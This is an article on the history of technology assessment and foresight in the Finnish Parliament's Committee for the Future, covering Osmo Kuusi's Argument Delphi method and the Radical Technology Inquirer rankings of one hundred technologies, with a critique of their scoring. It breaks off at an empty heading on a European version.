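# The Finland Futures Research Centre and technology assessment in the Finnish Parliament

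## The Committee for the Future, the research centre and technology assessment before 2012

The Committee for the Future is a standing committee of the Finnish Parliament. Its 17 members are all members of parliament (MPs), and its counterpart in the cabinet is the Prime Minister. Its main duty, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, is to prepare Parliament's reply to the report on the future that each Government submits at least once in its term. It seldom handles bills and works mostly on projects it chooses itself. Since 1996 it has also carried out Parliament's technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely social effects to inform political decisions. The Committee relies heavily on foresight, the systematic exploration of possible futures to guide present choices. It has drawn on researchers tied to the Finland Futures Research Centre (FFRC),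 a futures research unit of the University of Turku. These ties were looser before 2012 than in the later partnership. Osmo Kuusi, the futures researcher who did most to shape the Committee's methods, did his early work for Parliament while other institutions employed him.

### How the Committee got its task

In 1992, during the worst recession in Finland's history, the Green MP Eero Paloheimo collected signatures from 167 of Parliament's 200 members for a bill requiring every new Government to report its plans for the long-term future. *The Model for Parliaments in the Future* (Arter 2000) describes the five years of private lobbying that led to those signatures. The Constitutional Law Committee rejected the bill but agreed that the Government should produce one such report. When the report arrived in autumn 1993, Parliament appointed a temporary committee to respond to it.

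That committee lapsed with the 1995 election, and technology assessment was the reason for reviving it. Martti Tiuri, a conservative MP and former professor of radio engineering, had promoted technology assessment for years through an association of researchers and MPs. In 1995 he secured 60,000 marks (about €10,000) for a working group to plan it. The group visited the assessment office of the German Bundestag. *The Emergence and Institutionalisation of Technology Assessment in Finland* (Miettinen, Eela and Rask 1999) reports that the group had no interest in visiting the Danish and Dutch bodies, which put more weight on public debate. Miettinen himself wrote the group's background report at VTT, the state technical research centre. The report proposed that an outside institute should run the assessments, and *Technology Assessment* (Kuusi 2005) records that it recommended VTT's own technology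 studies group.

Parliament gave responsibility for technology assessment to a revived Committee in February 1996 and never chose an institute. Each project went to a different contractor and was overseen by a steering group of MPs. About half of these MPs came from the Committee and half from other committees with an interest in the subject. Miettinen and his co-authors warned that without permanent staff the activity could remain small and amateurish.

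The Committee became permanent in 2000, after a plenary vote of 96 to 73 in December 1999 that overrode the Constitutional Law Committee. Opponents objected that a body without bills or a share in the budget was no real committee. Paula Tiihonen, its secretary from the start, took the opposite view in *Revamping the work of the Committee for the Future* (Tiihonen 2011), a memorandum from the end of the 2007–2011 term. She feared that routine legislative work would destroy the Committee's character as a think tank, though she conceded that ambitious politicians might lose interest in a committee with so little direct influence. Arter's survey of the members in early 2000 gives that concern some support. Of the twelve who replied, out of 17, half thought that other MPs saw the Committee as a low-status body, and none thought its status high.

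### The research centre in Turku

FFRC was founded in 1992, but the plan for a research centre was older than the recession. Three universities in the Turku area had set up a working group on a joint futures unit at the end of the 1970s. A committee appointed by the Ministry of Education reported on futures research in 1989, and a follow-up group then proposed the centre. Tiihonen attributes the founding of both FFRC and the Committee to the wish to build a national foresight system in response to the recession. The recession may have helped the proposal through, but it cannot have prompted it. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an overview by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary assessment bodies, gives Tiihonen's explanation in nearly the same words, but it lists Tiihonen as the contact and so is hardly an independent source.

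Both of the ministry's groups wanted VTT to develop technology assessment skills, so FFRC began without an assigned part in that work. Its researchers could contribute to the Committee's work by appearing as expert witnesses, since Finnish committees customarily hear scientists, or by writing commissioned studies. The technology assessment commissions went to others. Kuusi lists ten projects up to 2003, and the organisations and outside experts in charge include VTT, the innovation fund Sitra, a small consultancy and the University of Jyväskylä, but not FFRC. Martti Parvinen, a professor at the University of Turku, took part in one, but FFRC then belonged to a separate institution, the Turku School of Economics and Business Administration.

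### What Kuusi did, and for whom

Kuusi published studies of home network services in 1987, biotechnology in 1991 and new materials in 1994. The Government Institute for Economic Research (VATT) published the last two in its series, along with his 1999 doctoral thesis, *Expertise in the Future Use of Generic Technologies*. He began advising the Committee at the end of that year. Sitra, which answers directly to Parliament, hired him for 2000 to support the assessments and extended the post twice, until the end of April 2003. From the end of 2003 he was responsible for the Committee's large project on the future of Finnish health care.

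Kuusi's contact address is at VATT in both the 2005 report and *Anticipating technological breakthroughs* (Kuusi and Meyer 2007). By 2011 Tiihonen counted him and Olli Hietanen as the Committee's two permanent experts. The University of Turku's *Osmo Kuusi*, a list of his publications, starts in 2014 and gives no dates of employment. On this evidence, the methods and assessments described below were the work of Kuusi, his co-authors, VATT and Sitra. FFRC inherited them through him, and any contribution of its own to the Committee's technology work came later.

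### Expert argument as evidence

Kuusi's thesis was about generic technologies, which have uses across many industries. Statistics are a poor guide to how these technologies will develop, because a long, steady trend may be about to break. Specialists might notice this, but their knowledge is often tacit, and fashion or loyalty may influence their judgement. Kuusi wanted a procedure that would bring out their reasons as well as their forecasts.

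He started from the Delphi method. In a conventional Delphi study the organisers survey a panel of experts several times by post, without revealing who gave which answer, and the panellists can revise their views in the light of the others'. Kuusi's version, the Argument Delphi, has three rounds:

1. The organisers interview each panellist for two to four hours on broad questions.
2. They turn the interviews into theses or scenarios, attach the arguments without names, and send everything back. The panellists take a position on each thesis and answer one another's arguments in writing.
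3. The panel meets face to face to interpret the results.

The final report is based mostly on the second round, because people argue differently once they can see who is speaking. The method also drops the goal of consensus, which Kuusi thought tends towards conservatism. He preferred to sharpen the differences between possible futures.

Anonymity is the contentious part. It protects panellists from a dominant colleague and lets them abandon a public position or suggest an idea that may prove foolish. But it also prevents others from comparing a speaker's claims with what the same person has said in public, and it lets panellists make groundless or self-serving arguments without consequence. Kuusi himself listed these advantages and drawbacks. The drawbacks matter more in a parliament than in a research institute, because MPs often cannot check an expert's statement and have to rely on the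 expert's reputation.

He suggested a rough formula for judging a proposed innovation, I × R × F × V, where I is the impact it would have, R its relevance to the people concerned, F its feasibility with the resources available, and V the validity of the claims made about the other three. Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal that nobody can build rightly scores zero, even if it scores 0.9 on every factor except feasibility. Adding the factors would give the same proposal 2.7 out of 4.

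Kuusi and the innovation researcher Martin Meyer then asked where the statements that experts debate in such studies come from. Their 2002 article, *Technological generalizations and leitbilder*, treated them as "technological generalisations", which extend a success already achieved in one setting to others. Some generalisations grow into a *leitbild* (German for "guiding image"), a shared goal that lets different professions work in the same direction and itself creates pressure to reach it. *Nanotechnology* (Meyer and Kuusi 2004) built these ideas into a model for combining different expectations about an emerging field, and discussed how far patents and publications could help to evaluate a leitbild.

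Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, are an example. A laboratory demonstrates that a nanotube can act as a switch. The generalisation is that nanotubes can replace other electronic components, and a possible leitbild is a dense memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off. To find out which guiding images were forming, Kuusi and Meyer used bibliographic coupling, which links two documents when both cite the same earlier work. Among recent nanotube patents, the technique led them to those of Nantero, a company whose main project was such a chip, called NRAM. They concluded that coupling was particularly suitable for anticipating breakthroughs. One case is limited evidence for that conclusion, especially in a field already generally agreed to be important. Shared citations can show that inventors are converging on a goal, but they are little help in judging whether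 the product will be cheap enough to sell.

### Three assessments

*Developments in parliamentary technology assessment in Finland* (Salo and Kuusi, 2001) discussed the Committee's work as a contribution to making science and technology policy more democratic. The Committee's first full assessment, on genetically modified plants in food production, gave limited support to that idea. VTT delivered about 200 pages of expert knowledge in 1998, and critics complained that recommendations were missing and that consumers had been given only a small place. MPs supervised the project through a steering group and took a larger part in the next round.

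The gerontechnology project, completed in 2001, examined which technologies could help old people to live independently at home. Members of the Committee rated fifteen criteria from 0 to 5. They rated contact among the elderly and between generations highest, at an average of 4.5, and savings for municipalities at only 3.2. Kuusi then drew up a futures table, a grid of eleven uncertain factors such as economic growth, immigration and the age at which the baby boomers would retire, with three possible developments for each. He developed five scenarios from the 177,147 possible combinations, concentrating on relations between the generations because the MPs had ranked them highest. The Committee accepted the conclusion, unusual for a technology project, that wide use of new devices would not always be the best solution and that helping the baby boomers to keep working longer would do more good.

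Energy 2010, also from 2001, dealt with the health effects of energy production while Parliament was preparing to decide on a new nuclear power station. Six specialists on radiation and combustion first commented on 19 theses. An Argument Delphi panel of 16 MPs and 20 outsiders then responded to the theses and to the specialists' anonymous comments. One thesis was that the final disposal of nuclear fuel was an unsolved problem and the source of nuclear power's most significant health effects. In the end, four panellists, three of them MPs, agreed and 27 disagreed. The Committee took this into account and left final disposal out of its list of the most significant nuclear problems. The vote is not a reliable measure of expert opinion, because the MPs' steering group had approved the panel and nine of the 20 outsiders came from energy companies or large energy users.

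Some MPs found the anonymous exchange manipulative. In November 2001 the Committee declared that oral hearings must remain the main way of consulting experts, with written methods as a supplement. Kuusi later wrote that the project had come close to a "credibility bomb detonation".

Kuusi changed the procedure for the next assessment, on human genome and stem cell research, which he and Parvinen finished in 2003. MPs stayed off the panel. Four respected figures, one each for genome research, stem cells, ethics and economics, nominated five experts each, and Kuusi asked them to include one person who disagreed with them as much as possible. The resulting 26 people gave interviews of two to three hours, and 27 panellists commented in the second round. The discussion centred on a national genome information centre, and the panel expected important uses of stem cells only after 2015. At the Committee's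 request, Sitra paid for a popular book, which the media covered widely in 2004, and officials began preparatory work on its proposals. Of the three projects, this one had the most visible effect outside Parliament and the least involvement from MPs.

### Finland beside five other countries

In 2002 Kuusi visited the parliamentary assessment bodies of Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Denmark and the United Kingdom and compared them with Finnish practice. His report came out in Finnish in 2003 and in English in 2005.

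| Body | Usual length of an assessment | Safeguard for quality and neutrality | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (TAB) | About 30 months | Scientific director of a research institute | €2,045,000 (2002) |
| Austria (ITA) | About 18 months | Researchers and members of the Academy of Sciences | Probably close to Denmark's |
| Switzerland (TA-Swiss) | About 24 months for studies | Expert panel for every project | Probably close to Denmark's |
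| Denmark (Board of Technology) | 4–18 months for wider projects | Open debate and counter-expertise | About €1.7 million |
| United Kingdom (POST) | 1–3 months for short notes | Independent unit, outside review of drafts | About €300,000 (2000) |
| Finland (Committee for the Future) | About 18 months | No clear practice | About €200,000, including Sitra's support |

Finnish technology assessment was unusual in that the MPs on the committee chose the topics, sat in the steering groups and wrote the political conclusions. Kuusi considered this the system's special strength, because MPs came to regard the findings as their own. A researcher told him that in Austria, by contrast, politicians who took part in assessments could lose a good place on their party's list of candidates. He also found the Finns more interested in opportunities than in threats, and the Germans and Swiss more interested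 in threats, though the German office disputed his reading.

The weaknesses came partly from the same arrangement. Nobody was responsible for checking scientific quality or political neutrality, so a single failure could discredit the whole activity. Ordinary citizens had almost no part in it, whereas the Danes regularly invited panels of 10 to 16 lay people to question experts and write a report. Funding was also short, at about a tenth of the German sum. Kuusi had worked on seven of the projects himself, so his remark that their quality was "rather high" deserves some caution. His criticisms are more credible because they fell largely on his own work.

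He proposed a permanent unit for assessment and foresight with a critical mass of expertise, and considered housing it at FFRC, VTT or his own institute, VATT, among other places. Tiihonen's 2011 account does not mention such a unit. By then Sitra's funding had ended, and the Committee had €73,000 a year for research, printing and translation, plus €5,000 a month for one special expert. It hoped instead to work more closely with FFRC and to form a pool of professor-level experts from the centre and its partner universities, who would help with studies and provide links to science. EPTA's overview of March 2013 still described the pool as an intention. Meanwhile, the Committee elected in 2011 had taken up radical technologies as one of its themes. According to *Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, 2022), in 2012 it commissioned Kuusi and the futurist Risto Linturi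 to develop the method of that name, which ranks one hundred emerging technologies by their expected effect on society.

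## How one hundred technologies were ranked, 2012–2018

The Committee looked at other organisations' methods before it paid for one of its own. In the 2011–2015 term it set up a Radical Technologies section, chaired by Finns Party MP Ville Vähämäki. Kuusi led the section's study of international technology foresight bodies, their methods and the futures they described. The Committee published the study as number 2/2013 in its series. In his preface to Linturi and Kuusi's *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (2018), Vähämäki recalled that the section had "learned from the best".

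He thought less of the many rankings of promising technologies then in circulation. In the preface to the first report, published in English as *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist 2015), he complained that hardly anyone could explain why one technology ranked above another. Nearly all the rankings also mixed laboratory ideas with products about to go on sale. He asked for a tool that would rank technologies more or less automatically and that the Committee could update regularly.

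Kuusi sketched a first version in 2012 as part of his study, and full development began in spring 2013. Toni Ahlqvist of VTT joined Linturi and Kuusi as the third author. The report lists Linturi and Kuusi under private companies and nobody under FFRC.

### The 2013 list

The three authors collected evidence from the internet with the help of a Facebook group of about 600 people, some 100 of whom suggested sources. They then gave each technology 25 values. Twenty of these were its expected impacts on twenty value-producing networks, meaning social functions such as logistics or health care. The other five concerned the technology's readiness and Finland's chances of profiting from it:

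*summary promise = sum of the 20 impacts × (2 × maturity + scientific interest + product development + Finnish know-how + Finnish access to customers)*

An impact could be 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20. Maturity ran from 1 to 4, scientific interest from 0 to 2, product development and know-how from 0 to 1, and access from 0 to 3. The bracket could reach 15. Linturi and Kuusi conceded that they had chosen the weights intuitively. They settled the 2,000 impact values in face-to-face sessions with Olli Hietanen, the Committee's permanent expert, and set the other 500 values themselves.

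They also made a global list, in which the two Finnish factors counted as zero. Most technologies moved by only a few places between the lists, but a technique for very fast wireless transmission ranked 49th globally and 29th for Finland.

Extremely dense processors came first on the global list. Open data and big data were second, and remote work freely organised over the internet was third. Augmented reality glasses, cloud schools and gamification followed, with cloud computing eighth and the self-driving car tenth. Digital technology dominated the top of the list, but AI ranked lower. Pattern recognition came 25th, speech recognition and translation 29th, recognition of people 32nd and recognition of emotions 36th. Neural networks had no entry of their own, and the description of big data listed machine learning as one of several techniques.

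### From news links to scores

Linturi and Kuusi rebuilt the scoring for the second full report, published in 2018, two years after an interim follow-up. They dropped the Finnish factors and moved the horizon to 2037. The Committee consulted trade unions, ministries and research institutes in place of the earlier work on export customers. Linturi, Vähämäki and colleagues, who developed or commissioned the method themselves, describe the new procedure in their 2022 article.

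The evidence again came from the Facebook group, which by then had up to 2,600 members. Every new discussion had to open with a link about a technical breakthrough or major advance. Linturi and Kuusi chose about 1,600 of these links, from some 400 publications. Slides by Linturi (2018) reproduce part of the log, which includes an AI program that beat an expert pilot in a dogfight, an automated lawyer that had won 64% of its cases and an aircraft that Airbus had 3D-printed. Linturi and Kuusi often preferred popular science pages to the original papers, because readers could open and understand them, and checked the facts where they thought it necessary. Using such pages makes the evidence easy to inspect but probably favours technologies with good publicity. The chosen links also came from a narrow group of 213 people, nearly all of them Finns and only 26 of them women.

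The links were sorted into ten groups and then into one hundred anticipated radical technologies. Each technology is a cluster of technical solutions that could remove the same bottleneck. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity, for example, but are separate entries because different problems hold them back. Big data, a single entry in 2013, became several because the unrealised potential had moved from gathering data to processing it. The number one hundred was chosen mainly because it is easy to communicate.

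They then gave each technology one of seven maturity levels:

1. A reliable research team has published a theoretical model showing that the principle works.
2. Laboratory tests have confirmed the model.
3. A laboratory prototype works, but cost or durability may still be a problem.
4. A functional prototype meets the requirements for commercial production.
5. Several well-funded companies are developing production versions, or one version is nearly finished.
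6. Customers are receiving products in growing numbers, and prices should fall considerably.
7. Competing products are on the market and demand is rising.

NASA has a similar scale, but the authors found that it took too little account of funding and market interest.

Linturi drew up the twenty networks from an intuitive list of human goals. He compared the list with industrial classifications and business directories until every type of organisation had a place. Churches, for instance, belong to the network for existential meaning. Each network has a dominant regime, the present way of serving its function, and a challenger regime, a rival way that new technologies could make possible. The table lists seven of the twenty networks.

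| Value-producing network | Dominant regime | Challenger regime |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger transport | Private cars with drivers, public transport | Autonomous transport as a service |
| Energy supply | Centralised and fossil sources | Renewable, decentralised sources and storage |
| Automation of work | Centralised automation, machines that people steer | Decentralised robotics based on AI and crowdsourcing |
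| Work and income | Salaried, specialised employment | Cooperation, self-sufficiency, micro-entrepreneurs |
| Health care | Health care system, general recommendations | Self-diagnosis, gamification, individual nutrition |
| Acquiring information | Certified research, reports, news | AI, crowdsourcing, personal instruments |
| Power structures | Regional and opaque power | Decisions organised by subject, independent of location |

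One hundred technologies and twenty networks give 2,000 pairs. Where Linturi and Kuusi had tangible evidence of an effect, they wrote and scored a weak signal, a short statement of how the technology might affect the network. One technology on Linturi's slides, the 3D printing of biological material, could help replace livestock farming (5 points under automation of work) and make dodo steaks possible (3 points under producing experiences). It had no statement for energy supply and scored 0 there.

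| Points | What the mature technology would do in the network | Average effect per person in developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring enough benefit to be worth using | No threshold |
| 3 | Have a tangible effect | €2–20 or 1–10 hours a year |
| 5 | Have a significant effect | €20–200 or 10–100 hours a year |
| 10 | Make the challenger regime possible, as one option | Over €200 a year, or a weekly effect on the lives of at least one person in ten |
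| 20 | Form a necessary, irreplaceable part of the challenger regime | The same as for 10 points |

The larger of the two effects, money or time, determines the score. Harmful effects also count. Ray guns, for example, earned one point in logistics because they could disrupt traffic. A high score therefore means that the authors expected a large change, welcome or not.

Eighty-eight experts invited by Finnish innovation organisations reviewed the results in 12 workshops, two on the overall structure and ten on the individual networks. Linturi and Kuusi then set the final scores. For most networks, the participants agreed on what the challenger regime would look like. Food was the exception, because fully robotic farming in the countryside seemed as credible as local production in cities. Linturi and Kuusi chose local production because it differed more clearly from present practice. Their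 choice is not evidence that local production is the likelier future, but the points for every food technology depend on it.

### The formula at work

The 2018 formula is simpler than its predecessor:

*anticipated total value = sum of impact points over the twenty networks × maturity level*

"Neural networks and deep learning" ranked first. It received 20 points in each of four networks: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. It received 10 points in each of seven others, 5 in another seven and 3 in the remaining two, for a total of 80 + 70 + 35 + 6 = 191 impact points. Its maturity level was 5, so its anticipated total value was 191 × 5 = 955.

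| Rank | Technology | Impact points | Maturity | Total value | Rank within the ten without maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 | 1 |
| 2 | Autonomous cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 | 3 |
| 3 | Environment scanning and positioning | 93 | 7 | 651 | 6= |
| 4 | AI doing local work globally | 159 | 4 | 636 | 2 |
| 5 | DNA reading and writing | 90 | 7 | 630 | 8= |
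| 6 | Rapid development of solar power | 84 | 7 | 588 | 10 |
| 7 | Commercial platforms for the sharing economy | 97 | 6 | 582 | 5 |
| 8 | Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 93 | 6 | 558 | 6= |
| 9 | Real-time 3D modelling of the environment | 90 | 6 | 540 | 8= |
| 10 | Material scanner (hyperspectral camera) | 103 | 5 | 515 | 4 |

If the top ten are re-ranked without the maturity multiplier, AI doing local work globally rises to second place and solar power falls to last. Linturi's slides give the scores of the first 25 technologies. If all 25 were ranked on impact points alone, growth in computing power (110) would enter the top ten in fourth place. The internet of things (98) and the recognition of faces and emotions (94) would also enter, while DNA, solar power and 3D modelling would drop out. All three newcomers were at level 4. Less mature technologies from outside the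 25 might also rise.

Weighting by maturity is reasonable for MPs who want to know which technologies will soon need attention. It is harder to defend as a forecast for 2037, because a technology at level 4 in 2018 had nineteen years to catch up.

The definition of the networks may also have helped neural networks reach the top. Five of the challenger regimes include AI by name, and a technology earns 20 points when the challenger regime cannot do without it. But if those five networks are left out for every technology, neural networks still come first with 630 points, ahead of solar power with 546.

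Impact points grow far more slowly than the effects they represent. A tenfold increase in money or time raises a technology's score from 3 points to 5, and the scale stops at 20 however large the effect. Many small effects can therefore outweigh one large one. Cloud computing received 57 impact points without any score of 20, while curing and preventing dementia received 44, including 20 in health care and 10 in existential meaning. The total value was 399 for cloud computing and 132 for dementia treatment. Linturi and colleagues use this pair to explain why technologies with many uses rank higher, but most of the gap comes from maturity, since cloud computing was at level 7 and dementia treatment at level 3.

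They rewarded breadth because a technology that many industries want should attract more investment, and because the internet had shown how much a widely useful technology can change. They designed the scoring with the internet of 1993 in mind. It could not have looked critical to any one network then, but it would probably have earned between 1 and 5 points in most of them, which they argue would have given it a high overall score.

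The arithmetic is less favourable than they suggest. Three points in each of the twenty networks make 60, which at maturity level 3 would give a total value of 180, half of what the 25th technology scored in 2018. They describe the internet applications of 1993 as immature, so the maturity multiplier would have pushed their example well down the list. The example also benefits from hindsight. Other technologies that looked just as widely useful in 1993, but came to little, would have scored equally well.

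### Expectations and preparations

Six of the top 25 technologies were AI in a narrow sense. Three were in the top ten, and the others were chatbots (17th), face and emotion recognition (22nd) and platforms for pattern recognition and other AI (24th). Linturi and Kuusi's scores show that they expected AI doing local work globally to be indispensable to new ways of acting at a distance, of learning and proving skills, and of organising power. They expected less of chatbots, giving them at most 10 points in any network. For acquiring information, they gave chatbots 5 points, the score for an effect of €20–200 or 10–100 hours per person a year.

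According to Parliament's summary in the Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*, several of the hundred technologies would each do more than the internet and smartphones to change organisations and everyday life. In his slides, Linturi also rates the potential benefits and harms of each network's transformation, with up to three pluses and three minuses. For the automation of work, labour productivity has three pluses and two minuses, while income differences and unemployment have two pluses and three minuses. For the transformation of power structures, freedom and democracy also have two pluses and three minuses.

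The Committee wanted to know how Parliament should respond. The project set out to find 100 legislative objectives and 100 future professions, and ended with 200 professions. A draft page on energy gives examples of both. The proposed laws would let households trade electricity with one another, allow small local grids to operate off the national network, permit wind power from kites, treat energy stores as part of the transmission grid, and regulate the storage of liquid fuels and the use of fuel cells. The rising occupations included local energy installers, people who forecast the state of energy stores, and inspectors of off-grid systems. In health care, Linturi and colleagues found that neither the law nor professional skills suited a move towards self-diagnosis.

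Four of the five energy proposals would remove obstacles to change, and the fifth, on fuels and fuel cells, would add control. The Committee acknowledged this slant. The preface to Ahlqvist's *Tulevaisuuden sosioteknisiä vastakkainasetteluja* (2019) quotes the Committee as saying that the recommendations set out what to do if Finland wants to make the change faster and easier. Whether to speed up or slow down the change was a separate question of values, which the Committee considered equally important.

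### Weaknesses of the scoring

Two people, Linturi and Kuusi, set the final scores. Linturi and colleagues reply that a score of 5 has to mean the same in logistics as in health care, and that no expert knows every field well enough to ensure this. They add that separate panels would need an unrealistic amount of time to learn one another's subjects. They also rejected using AI for the task, although later rounds did use it. This is a good argument for a small team, but a second team could still have scored a sample of the pairs independently, which would have shown how far the results depended on Linturi and Kuusi. The 2013 report credits Linturi with greater expertise in information technology and Kuusi with greater expertise in biotechnology and materials, so the scores for AI technologies may rest largely on one person's judgement.

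The ranking also simplifies by giving each technology a single maturity level for all twenty networks. In 2018, augmented reality glasses were nearly ready for remote maintenance work but much too bulky and expensive for entertainment. The authors lacked the resources to set 2,000 separate levels, and they argue that investment in one use generally makes a technology more mature for others. This is plausible where investment lowers component prices, but less convincing where the obstacle is a law or a lack of suitable applications.

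The method also leaves out how technologies and networks would influence each other between 2018 and 2037, when an early choice may close off later ones. The authors partly avoid this problem by treating each entry as a group of competing solutions, so they can anticipate that batteries will improve without predicting which kind will win. They accept that this is little help in judging how urgently to invest in a particular technology, and suggest that Kuusi and Meyer's work on technological generalisations could improve later versions.

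The paper calls the order of the technologies only indicative, because the scoring is coarse. It does not discuss a further problem with the formula. Maturity is an ordinal scale, so level 6 is higher than level 3 but not measurably twice as high, yet the formula doubles the score. If the levels were numbered from 4 to 10 instead of from 1 to 7, their order would stay the same, but AI doing local work globally would overtake autonomous vehicles, by 1,113 points to 1,072. Even with the original numbers, only 40 points separate second place from fifth, and ten more points in a single network would have lifted AI doing local work globally from fourth to second. Such small gaps in rank are meaningless. The lead of neural networks is more robust, since they would have come first even at maturity level 4, with 764 points.

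## How the rankings were tested and used, 2016–2023

When the Committee commissioned the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) in 2012, it also wanted to see how the evaluations would change over time. Only a repeated assessment could show which promising technologies would disappoint and which others would advance faster than expected. The Committee published the first check two and a half years after the 2013 list, as its publication 2/2016.

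### The 2016 follow-up

*Technological change 2013–2016* (Linturi, 2016) reviewed the hundred technologies using about a thousand links to news published since September 2013. The links came from 132 members of the Facebook group, which had grown to 1,660 people. Linturi summarised what had happened to each technology and recommended keeping, changing or removing its entry. The review also rated each technology's progress, with 5 as the highest mark. Linturi did not run the 2013 formula again or assign new maturity levels, so the ratings show how far a technology seemed to have moved but not what stage it had reached.

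He then split the technologies into four groups of 25 by their place in the 2013 Finnish ranking. From top to bottom, the groups' average ratings were 3.64, 3.36, 3.00 and 2.76. The gap between the top and bottom groups was slightly wider with the global ranking. Ten of the top 25 technologies received a 5, including DNA sequencing, augmented reality glasses, self-driving cars and solar energy. Linturi called the result a very important achievement for anticipation, and Vähämäki wrote in the foreword that the model could predict the speed and probability of progress.

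A useful ranking would produce this order, but the gaps between the groups are small. With 25 technologies in each group, the averages correspond to totals of 91, 84, 75 and 69 points. The top group would have tied with the second if seven of its technologies had each scored one point less.

Linturi had also helped make the ranking he was now checking. He attributed the ratings to an expert assessment of the links but did not name the experts. His steering group included Kuusi and Ahlqvist, his co-authors in 2013, as well as Vähämäki and Hietanen. Asterisks beside each technology's name show which quarter of the 2013 list it came from, so the raters probably knew the earlier result when they judged progress.

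The forecast and the outcome also overlap, because maturity, scientific interest and product development raised a technology's score in the 2013 formula. A technology that many companies were already developing was likely to make more news by 2016, whatever its uses. Linturi admitted that the result was in a way no surprise for this reason. He preferred to explain it by breadth of demand, arguing that a technology blocked by power structures in one value-producing network can advance through another. Linturi and colleagues repeated this explanation in 2022 but added that they had not investigated it empirically. One way to test it would be to rank the technologies by their 2013 maturity and development activity alone, then check whether adding the twenty impact scores improves the prediction.

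They also acknowledged "some clear misses". The clearest in the follow-up is a radio technique using twisted beams, which was supposed to transmit 2.5 terabytes per second. It ranked in the second quarter of the Finnish list, but Linturi judged it so hard to control that he expected no applications soon and recommended removing it. He saw no development in nanoradios and little in magnetic levitation, but both had ranked in the bottom quarter, so their lack of progress supports the ranking.

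Some of the apparent successes have since faltered. Linturi listed trains in vacuum tubes among the technologies from the lower groups that were advancing fast, partly because a test track was under construction in California. Hyperloop One, a leading company in the field, closed at the end of 2023 without opening a commercial line. Anyone who rates technologies from two and a half years of news can easily mistake publicity for technical progress.

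The averages also leave out technologies the 2013 list missed. Linturi proposed about fifteen new categories, among them blockchain, the internet of things, general AI and "verbots" (robots that communicate in words). A fair test would have to count such omissions and use raters who had no part in the ranking, did not know each technology's rank, and applied criteria fixed in advance, such as prices, sales or numbers of users.

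### Growth between the 2013 and 2018 rounds

Linturi and colleagues made a second comparison in 2022, this time between value-producing networks. For each network they compared the combined value of all one hundred technologies in the two rounds:

*growth = 10 × log₁₀ (total value in 2018 ÷ total value in 2013)*

On this scale, 3 means the total roughly doubled and 10 means it rose tenfold. Passenger transport came first with 6.7, so its total had grown almost fivefold (10^0.67 ≈ 4.7).

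| Place | Value-producing network | Growth figure | 2018 total as a multiple of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passenger transport | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Logistics | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 | Work and income | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | Automation of work | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 9 | Acquiring information | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 15 | Health care | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 17 | Energy supply | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 19 | Proficiency and its proof | 1.0 | 1.3 |
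| 20 | Redressing disabilities | 0.8 | 1.2 |

They took the figures as a sign of how fast the challenger regimes were advancing. They suggested that education ("proficiency and its proof") was advancing slowly because its institutions were entrenched, and technology for disabled people because it attracted little investment. If Parliament wanted change in these areas, removing legal obstacles would probably not be enough, and more active support would be needed.

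This reading is right only if the scores rose because the technologies had advanced, and too much else changed between the rounds to be sure. Linturi and Kuusi replaced the formula, redefined many of the hundred entries and moved from a four-level to a seven-level maturity scale. They also had far more evidence in 2018. Because effects without evidence score zero, a wider search can raise the totals even if the technologies have not advanced.

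The networks also differed. In 2016 Linturi listed twenty new headings that followed the 2013 classification. The networks ranked third and fourth for growth, "work and income" and "automation of work", have no obvious counterparts among them.

Linturi and colleagues say the rounds remained "sufficiently comparable" at the level of the networks, though in the same article they describe the evaluation of technologies as "completely redesigned". Their claim is more plausible for the order of the networks than for the size of the increases, because multiplying every total by the same amount would not change the order. But new entries and new network definitions would affect some of the twenty networks more than others, and so could change the order. Scoring the 2013 evidence by the 2018 rules would show how much of the growth is real.

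Events outside technology also made the rankings harder to interpret. While the article was under review, the authors noted that COVID-19 had suddenly made distance learning necessary and that the war in Ukraine seemed to be speeding up the change in energy supply. The networks for distance learning and energy supply were both near the bottom of their table.

### The 2018 expectations seen from 2026

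The 2018 ranking put neural networks first, and they now underlie the AI systems that people use to write, program and look for information. The ranking was successful here but late, because deep learning had already transformed image recognition in 2012, and a program using it had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The 2013 list was a harder test of foresight, and it had no separate entry for neural networks.

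Linturi and Kuusi had also made their entries broad on purpose, and "Neural networks and deep learning" was so broad that it could hardly fail. It covers image recognition, protein structure prediction and conversation, and progress in any of these would have counted as a success.

Linturi and Kuusi were less successful at ranking specific systems. They put the right family of technologies at the top but underrated chatbots, through which most people would come to use those technologies. Chatbots came 17th in 2018, with only 5 points for acquiring information, but so many people now use them every week that they would qualify for 10.

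Linturi and colleagues rejected AI scoring in 2022 because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs and weaker still at imagining new ways to meet them. In *Societal transformations 2026*, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used AI assistance for a new round of the inquiry.

The growth table was a poor guide to where AI would have its first effects. Passenger transport ranked first, but most people still travel in vehicles with human drivers. Education ranked second from last, but students started using chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and teachers could no longer rely on a written essay as proof of skill.

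Autonomous cars and trucks ranked second in 2018 and were then at maturity level 5. Waymo and several Chinese companies now sell rides in driverless cars, but only in certain cities. This fits level 6, at which customers receive the product in growing numbers, so the technology has climbed about one level in eight years. The forecast ran to 2037 and has not failed. One of its more specific parts, a challenger regime of autonomous transport as a service, has done well so far, since driverless cars have reached the public mainly as taxis.

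### The European version

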